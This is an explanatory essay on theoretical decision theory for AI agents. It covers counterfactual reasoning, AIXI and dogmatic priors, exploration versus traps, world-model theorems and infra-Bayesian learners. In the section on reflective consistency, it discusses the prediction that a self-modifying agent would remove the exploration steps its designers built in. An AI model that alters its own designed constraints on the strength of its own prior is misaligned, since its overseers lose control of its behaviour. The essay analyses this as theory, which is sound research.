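Including more of the world in the model helps less when the change concerns the agent's own action. The calculation of the fall from the cliff began with a healthy person already over the edge, but the laws of motion do not determine that starting point. In a deterministic world, a person who steps off must have differed beforehand, perhaps by having a brain lesion or a wish to jump, and the same laws describe what follows in either case. The agent therefore has to add the assumption that its action changes while everything else about the present stays the same.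 Diffractor's criterion does not supply this assumption.

### Facts about the agent's own program

Diffractor is unsure but suggests that mathematics, including questions about which algorithms an agent controls, falls somewhere between bandits and physics. Mathematics has compact rules, which let someone multiply 4,127 by 389 without ever having done it before. But it has no starting conditions that could have been different, and the output of Emmy's program is as fixed as that product.

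*Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, another forum post, describes the resulting difficulty. For physical events, people have a causal model that indicates what to hold constant. For mathematical facts, the best available tool is a logical inductor, which gives only the probabilities of combinations of statements. Suppose it assigns probability 1/4 to each combination of truth values for two statements, A and B, and both are in fact false. If we hold B fixed, then B would still have been false had A been true. But we could equally hold fixed the fact that A and B have the same truth value, and then B would have been true. The probabilities do not favour either choice.

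Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues that it is a mistake to suppose that a known program returns something it does not, because the supposition soon leads to a contradiction. Taylor describes two alternatives.

*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the agent is still uncertain about its action, it can consider statements of the form "if I take this action, that result follows" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Once the action is known, all such statements about the other actions are trivially true, so an observer with more computing power cannot use them to judge the choice. An agent that becomes certain of its action too early also faces the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, and probably needs something like the chicken rule.

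*Policy-dependent source code*, the view Taylor prefers, holds that if an agent had acted differently, it would have had a different program and would have seen that program when it inspected its code. This involves no contradiction, and the agent can evaluate other actions even given a proof of what its actual program does. But it requires supposing a different past, in which the programmers wrote a different program.

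In Diffractor's terms, policy-dependent source code brings the problem closer to physics. The program is a starting condition that one can vary, then run to work out the consequences. Demski objects that varying the program may change too much else. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it considers worlds in which its program would go right despite that experience. Such worlds may be unusual in other ways, and in them going right might yield 100. The agent could then go right for no good reason. This difficulty resembles that of the brain lesion, with an unusual program in place of an unusual brain. Taylor replies that supposing a perfect optimiser goes right would be stranger still, but acknowledges that the theory is unfinished.

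### Theorems about capable agents

Diffractor claims that people handle new situations by using rules about how the world responds to changes. A later mathematical result by Richens and Everitt partly parallels this claim. They prove that in almost all decision tasks, if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its behaviour contains an approximately correct causal model of that environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment by making random decisions. To do well, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

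The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed and that its decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. A medical diagnosis can satisfy the second assumption, but most actions do not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other decisions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions that change the environment. They study agents that pursue goals with many steps, and show how to extract a model from an agent's choices. One asks the agent to bet on whether an action will lead to a certain state at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more often. If an agent facing 100 attempts switches its bet at around *k* = 30, its behaviour implies a probability of about 0.3. The authors prove that the error in an estimate of a probability P is at most

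√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 for a probability of 0.5. For a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned about rare outcomes.

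These results support Diffractor's view that broad competence requires knowing what actions would do, but they don't show that the knowledge has to be compact. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where a plain table of 2,000 probabilities would satisfy the theorem. The results also don't show that an agent can avoid exploration, since the agents in that test learned from the results of random actions. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other and that the agent observes everything. It doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, as in a single round of the five-and-ten problem. It also treats the agent as a function outside the environment, so it fits Alexei at his video game better than it fits Emmy.

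*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or observe only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and also proves a limit on what the agent's world model contains. The model can give the probability of each result for each action, but it generally cannot be used to work out what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time. The same hidden coin might decide both results, or each action might have its own coin. If one action fails, the other would have failed too in the first case, but would have had an even chance of success in the second. An agent still choosing between the actions does not need to know which case it is in, because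 each action succeeds half the time either way.

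## Relying on a prior instead of forced exploration

### AIXI

Several compact models can fit the same evidence and still disagree about untried actions, so an agent needs a way to choose among them. It can use a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to possible environments before it observes anything. Diffractor compares this approach with exploration by looking at AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

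AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every world that a program could simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight. It values a policy π, a rule that picks an action after any possible history, at

V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V_ν(π).

The sum runs over all environments ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V_ν(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns in ν, with later rewards usually counting for less. AIXI follows the policy with the highest sum. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. As observations arrive, AIXI eliminates the programs that contradict them.

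No computer can run AIXI. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but the program can never determine whether the series has settled. For this reason, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm.

### Predictions without division

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write ν(e‖a) for the probability that environment ν produces the observations and rewards *e* when the agent takes the actions *a*. They point out that this is not a conditional probability, despite the similar notation. Each environment is a program that takes the actions as input and assigns them no probability, so there is no P(a) to divide by. AIXI can predict the result of an action it never takes by running each program with that action as input.

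Suppose AIXI plays the five-and-ten game and has only ever taken the $5 bill. One program pays the amount printed on whichever bill the agent takes. Another pays $5 for the $5 bill and nothing for the $10 bill. Both fit everything AIXI has seen. Conditioning on taking the $10 bill could give 0/0. If the second program is 10 bits longer and these are the only two candidates, AIXI gives it a probability of 1/1,025. AIXI therefore values the $10 bill at about $9.99 and takes it.

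Diffractor notes that relying on a prior works for much the same reason people can apply physical laws to situations they have never met, and that it requires the world to be fairly simple. There is no general guarantee that it works for actions the agent doesn't take. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, but generally not of what it doesn't do.

The method also assumes that the agent is outside the programs it considers, like Alexei playing his video game. None of these programs could contain AIXI, because they are computable and AIXI is not. Emmy is inside her environment and, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, too small to store an accurate, detailed model of all of it, so she may not have even one correct hypothesis to give weight to. The method therefore avoids the question of what it would mean for a known program to return a different output.

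### Priors that prevent learning

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's prior does too. This matters little for an agent that only predicts a sequence, because it soon sees evidence against each wrong prediction. When the sequence follows a computable rule, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. An agent that acts can avoid the evidence that would correct it, and Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable protection against a badly chosen language.

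Their proof starts with any computable policy and adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A *dogmatic prior* gives this environment a high probability. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment and the normal one make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative probabilities.

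For example, suppose obeying gives a reward of 0.6 per round. Deviating gives 1 per round, unless the punishing world is real, in which case the agent gets nothing from then on. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the punishing world, its expected reward for deviating is 1 − *p* per round, so it obeys whenever *p* is above 0.4. At *p* = 0.5 it obeys and gets 0.6 per round forever, even if it could safely have gotten 1. At *p* = 0.3 it deviates and learns after one round whether the punishing world is real.

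More generally, the theorem shows that for any threshold ε, there is a prior under which the agent follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent still assigns the punishing world a probability of about 91%, so it expects to earn at most 0.09 by deviating. The policy can be very poor. In a task that rewards correct guesses about binary digits, such a prior can make AIXI keep guessing only a third correctly, while random guessing would get half.

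### Exploration and traps

Exploration would solve this problem, because the agent would eventually deviate and learn the truth. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed to do extra exploration. In every computable environment, the average gap between BayesExp's performance and the best possible shrinks to zero, whatever its prior.

However, that standard compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent can meet it by falling into a *trap*, a situation that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve, because even the best policy may get very little reward there. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

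*Musings on Exploration* gives examples of actions that nobody should explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent tries a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The table also includes two schedules that lower this probability over time.

| Steps | Survival if the probability is always 0.001 | Survival if it is 1/(n+1) at step n | Survival if it is 1/(n+1)² at step n |
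|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 50% |

Exploring more and more rarely does not resolve the conflict. With independent exploration steps, an agent tries every action infinitely often only if the probabilities of exploring each action add up to infinity, and in that case its chance of surviving when some action is fatal falls to zero. On the 1/(n+1)² schedule it may survive, but only because it soon stops exploring. *Musings on Exploration* adds that the usual logical-inductor setting hides this danger by scoring each round separately, so that a mistake in one round cannot affect the next.

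### Diffractor's two conclusions

Diffractor concludes that a bad prior is a smaller risk than forced exploration, and simply advises "don't be born with a bad prior". A bad prior harms only the agents that have one, whereas forced exploration leads to bad outcomes in every world with irreversible traps.

That advice is hard to follow without a test for bad priors. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that short programs can translate between the chosen language and a reference language, but this only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. The requirement may also fail to exclude bad priors, since ordinary programs in the language behind their dogmatic prior for ε = 0.1 are only about four bits longer than in the original language.

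*Musings on Exploration* is more optimistic about reasonable priors. A law of nature that applies to a single action takes extra bits to describe, and 20 extra bits reduce a world's prior weight by a factor of about a million. Most false traps would also conflict with evidence from elsewhere, such as small nuclear tests or particle collisions at lower energies. A commenter replies that a prior also contains simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then become manipulative, and that earlier evidence does not help against these. Both the post and the commenter suggest letting the agent defer to a human when it suspects a trap.

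Diffractor also concludes that exploration steps are *reflectively inconsistent*, meaning that an agent examining its own design would judge them to be a loss. AIXI experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up. Suppose it has 100 rounds and a lever that always gives a reward of 0.6. There is a 0.3 probability that a second, untried lever gives 1 every time, and otherwise it always gives 0.

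| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Use only the known lever | 60 |
| Try the other lever once, then keep the better one | 71.6 |
| Try the other lever, if a bad result also disables the known lever | 30 |

AIXI tries the new lever when it can go back and leaves it alone when it cannot. Forcing it to experiment would change its behaviour only where it expected the experiment to do harm. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.5, a single forced deviation with probability 0.001 lowers the expected reward per round from 0.6 to 0.5999. *Musings on Exploration* therefore predicts that an agent able to modify itself would remove its exploration steps.

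The calculation is correct, but it relies on the agent's own prior. If the punishing world is not real, the agent loses by removing the rule and never finds out. The argument shows that the agent would reject exploration, but it gives no reassurance to someone who doubts the prior.

### Replies to the case against exploration

One reply under *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent would keep its exploration steps if they were useful and it could see why. An agent with the chicken rule might recognise that without the rule it could no longer reason about the actions it doesn't take. A property "tiles" if agents maintain it over time, including when they modify themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, whereas Löb's theorem was an obstacle in earlier work on agents that rely on proofs.

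The reply and Diffractor's argument concern different agents. AIXI can evaluate an action it doesn't take without exploring, so an exploration step only interferes with its plans. An agent that conditions on its actions has to explore to get the estimates it would use to judge whether exploring is worthwhile, so it has good reason to keep exploring until it has another way to form those estimates.

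Another commenter argues that whether a situation counts as a trap depends on how we divide uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B has even odds. If this is one environment with random results, A is the better choice. If it is a mixture of deterministic environments, A leads to hell in some of them, and the agent cannot find out which one it is in before it commits. A Bayesian agent chooses A either way, because its behaviour depends only on the combined probabilities. The commenter concludes that no design can be nearly certain to handle every trap, but that we can aim for an agent that acts optimally given our own beliefs.

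The same commenter gives a practical reason to use algorithms that explore. Finding the policy that makes the best use of a prior can take far more computation than drawing one hypothesis at random and acting on it. Exploration may therefore be a less computationally demanding substitute for planning experiments well.

Another reply suggests leaving most of the exploration to simpler versions of an agent, since logical-inductor agents can learn from these. Each agent would still have some chance of exploring fatally, but few would actually do so. The post's author answers that the standard design explores infinitely often anyway, so learning from others would not make an agent explore less. The suggestion works best when the environment is itself a known program, as in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent can then simulate a fatal mistake without making it.

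### Actions as inputs to a logical inductor

A comment on Diffractor's post compares AIXI with a proposal for logical inductors by Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (a Garrabrant inductor is a logical inductor). In an ordinary inductor, the agent's action is one more statement for traders to bet on. Benson-Tilsen instead gives the traders a possible action as input, and the agent decides as follows:

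1. For each available action, the traders receive that action and place their bets on mathematical statements.
2. The bets produce a separate set of probabilities for each action.
3. The agent uses each set to calculate the expected utility of its action, and takes the action with the highest.
4. The traders gain or lose money only on the bets they made when given the action that the agent really took.

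Every action therefore has a prediction, even if the agent is certain not to take it, but nothing guarantees that the prediction is accurate. As with conditional bets, a wealthy trader can undervalue the $10 bill and never lose money for it, because the agent keeps taking the $5.

Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from such spurious counterfactuals and presents it as a natural baseline. Like AIXI, the scheme replaces an undefined ratio with a definite answer that depends on the agent's starting point, which is the prior in AIXI and largely the traders' initial wealth here.

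### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor went on to develop with Vanessa Kosoy, addresses AIXI's assumption that a complete and correct description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment open. It gives each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges the action by the worst of them. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define the value of an action *x* under a hypothesis *h* as

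v(x) = min E_P[r(x, y)], taken over all distributions P in h(x),

where *r(x, y)* is the reward when the action leads to outcome *y*. Suppose one lever always pays 0.6, and another pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.9. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over that range values the uncertain lever at 0.65 and pulls it. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats the whole range as open values it at 0.4 and pulls the reliable one.

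This protects the agent against gaps in its models but not against a dogmatic prior. If one hypothesis leaves open whether the punishing world is real, the worst result of deviating is 0. The agent then obeys no matter how unlikely that world is, whereas the Bayesian agent deviated once *p* fell below 0.4.

Infra-Bayesian agents also have to explore. Kosoy and Pathak study *robust bandits*, a term from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), in which an adversary chooses each outcome's distribution from a set that the learner does not know. Their simplest learner pulls one lever for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside its current estimate of what is possible, the learner widens the estimate. It then pulls the lever with the best worst case under that estimate. Because the estimate starts too narrow, it omits some bad outcomes, so the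 learner overrates levers it knows little about and tries them.

Kosoy and Pathak measure how far the learner's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis. For the simplest learner, the shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). A better learner reduces this to roughly √T and runs in polynomial time. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfalls over a million rounds would be 10,000 and 1,000. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient learner. Bandit problems contain no traps, since every lever remains available in the next round.

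*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for simple decisions whose effects do not carry over to later rounds. In an environment with uncertainty that it could not express as probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case losses than standard learning agents. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where exploration taught logical-inductor agents to take both boxes. Under its hypotheses, the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

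When an observation rules out some possibilities, this agent keeps a record of the reward it expected in those cases and adds it as a constant to its later calculations. The aim is *dynamic consistency*, meaning that a plan that looked best before the observation should still look best afterwards. Diffractor objected that exploration steps fail a similar test because they make the agent depart from the plan it considers best.

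### Testing what hypotheses promise

Testing remains central in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). The theory does not assume that an agent knows every logical truth, and it allows environments that contain descriptions of the agent. Roughly, it requires the agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and to follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true.

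In the five-and-ten game, one hypothesis might promise $10 for taking the $10 bill, and another $5 for taking the $5 bill. Both promises prove accurate when the agent tests them, so the agent follows the higher one. A hypothesis that the $10 bill is worthless cannot prevent this, because the agent still tests the higher promise.

But repeated testing brings back the danger of traps. A hypothesis can predict a large reward for a fatal action, and the agent may learn that the prediction is false only by taking that action. With a simplicity prior, the agent could foresee the danger if it followed from laws the agent had already learned, but a rule that requires testing every hypothesis would make the agent take the action anyway.
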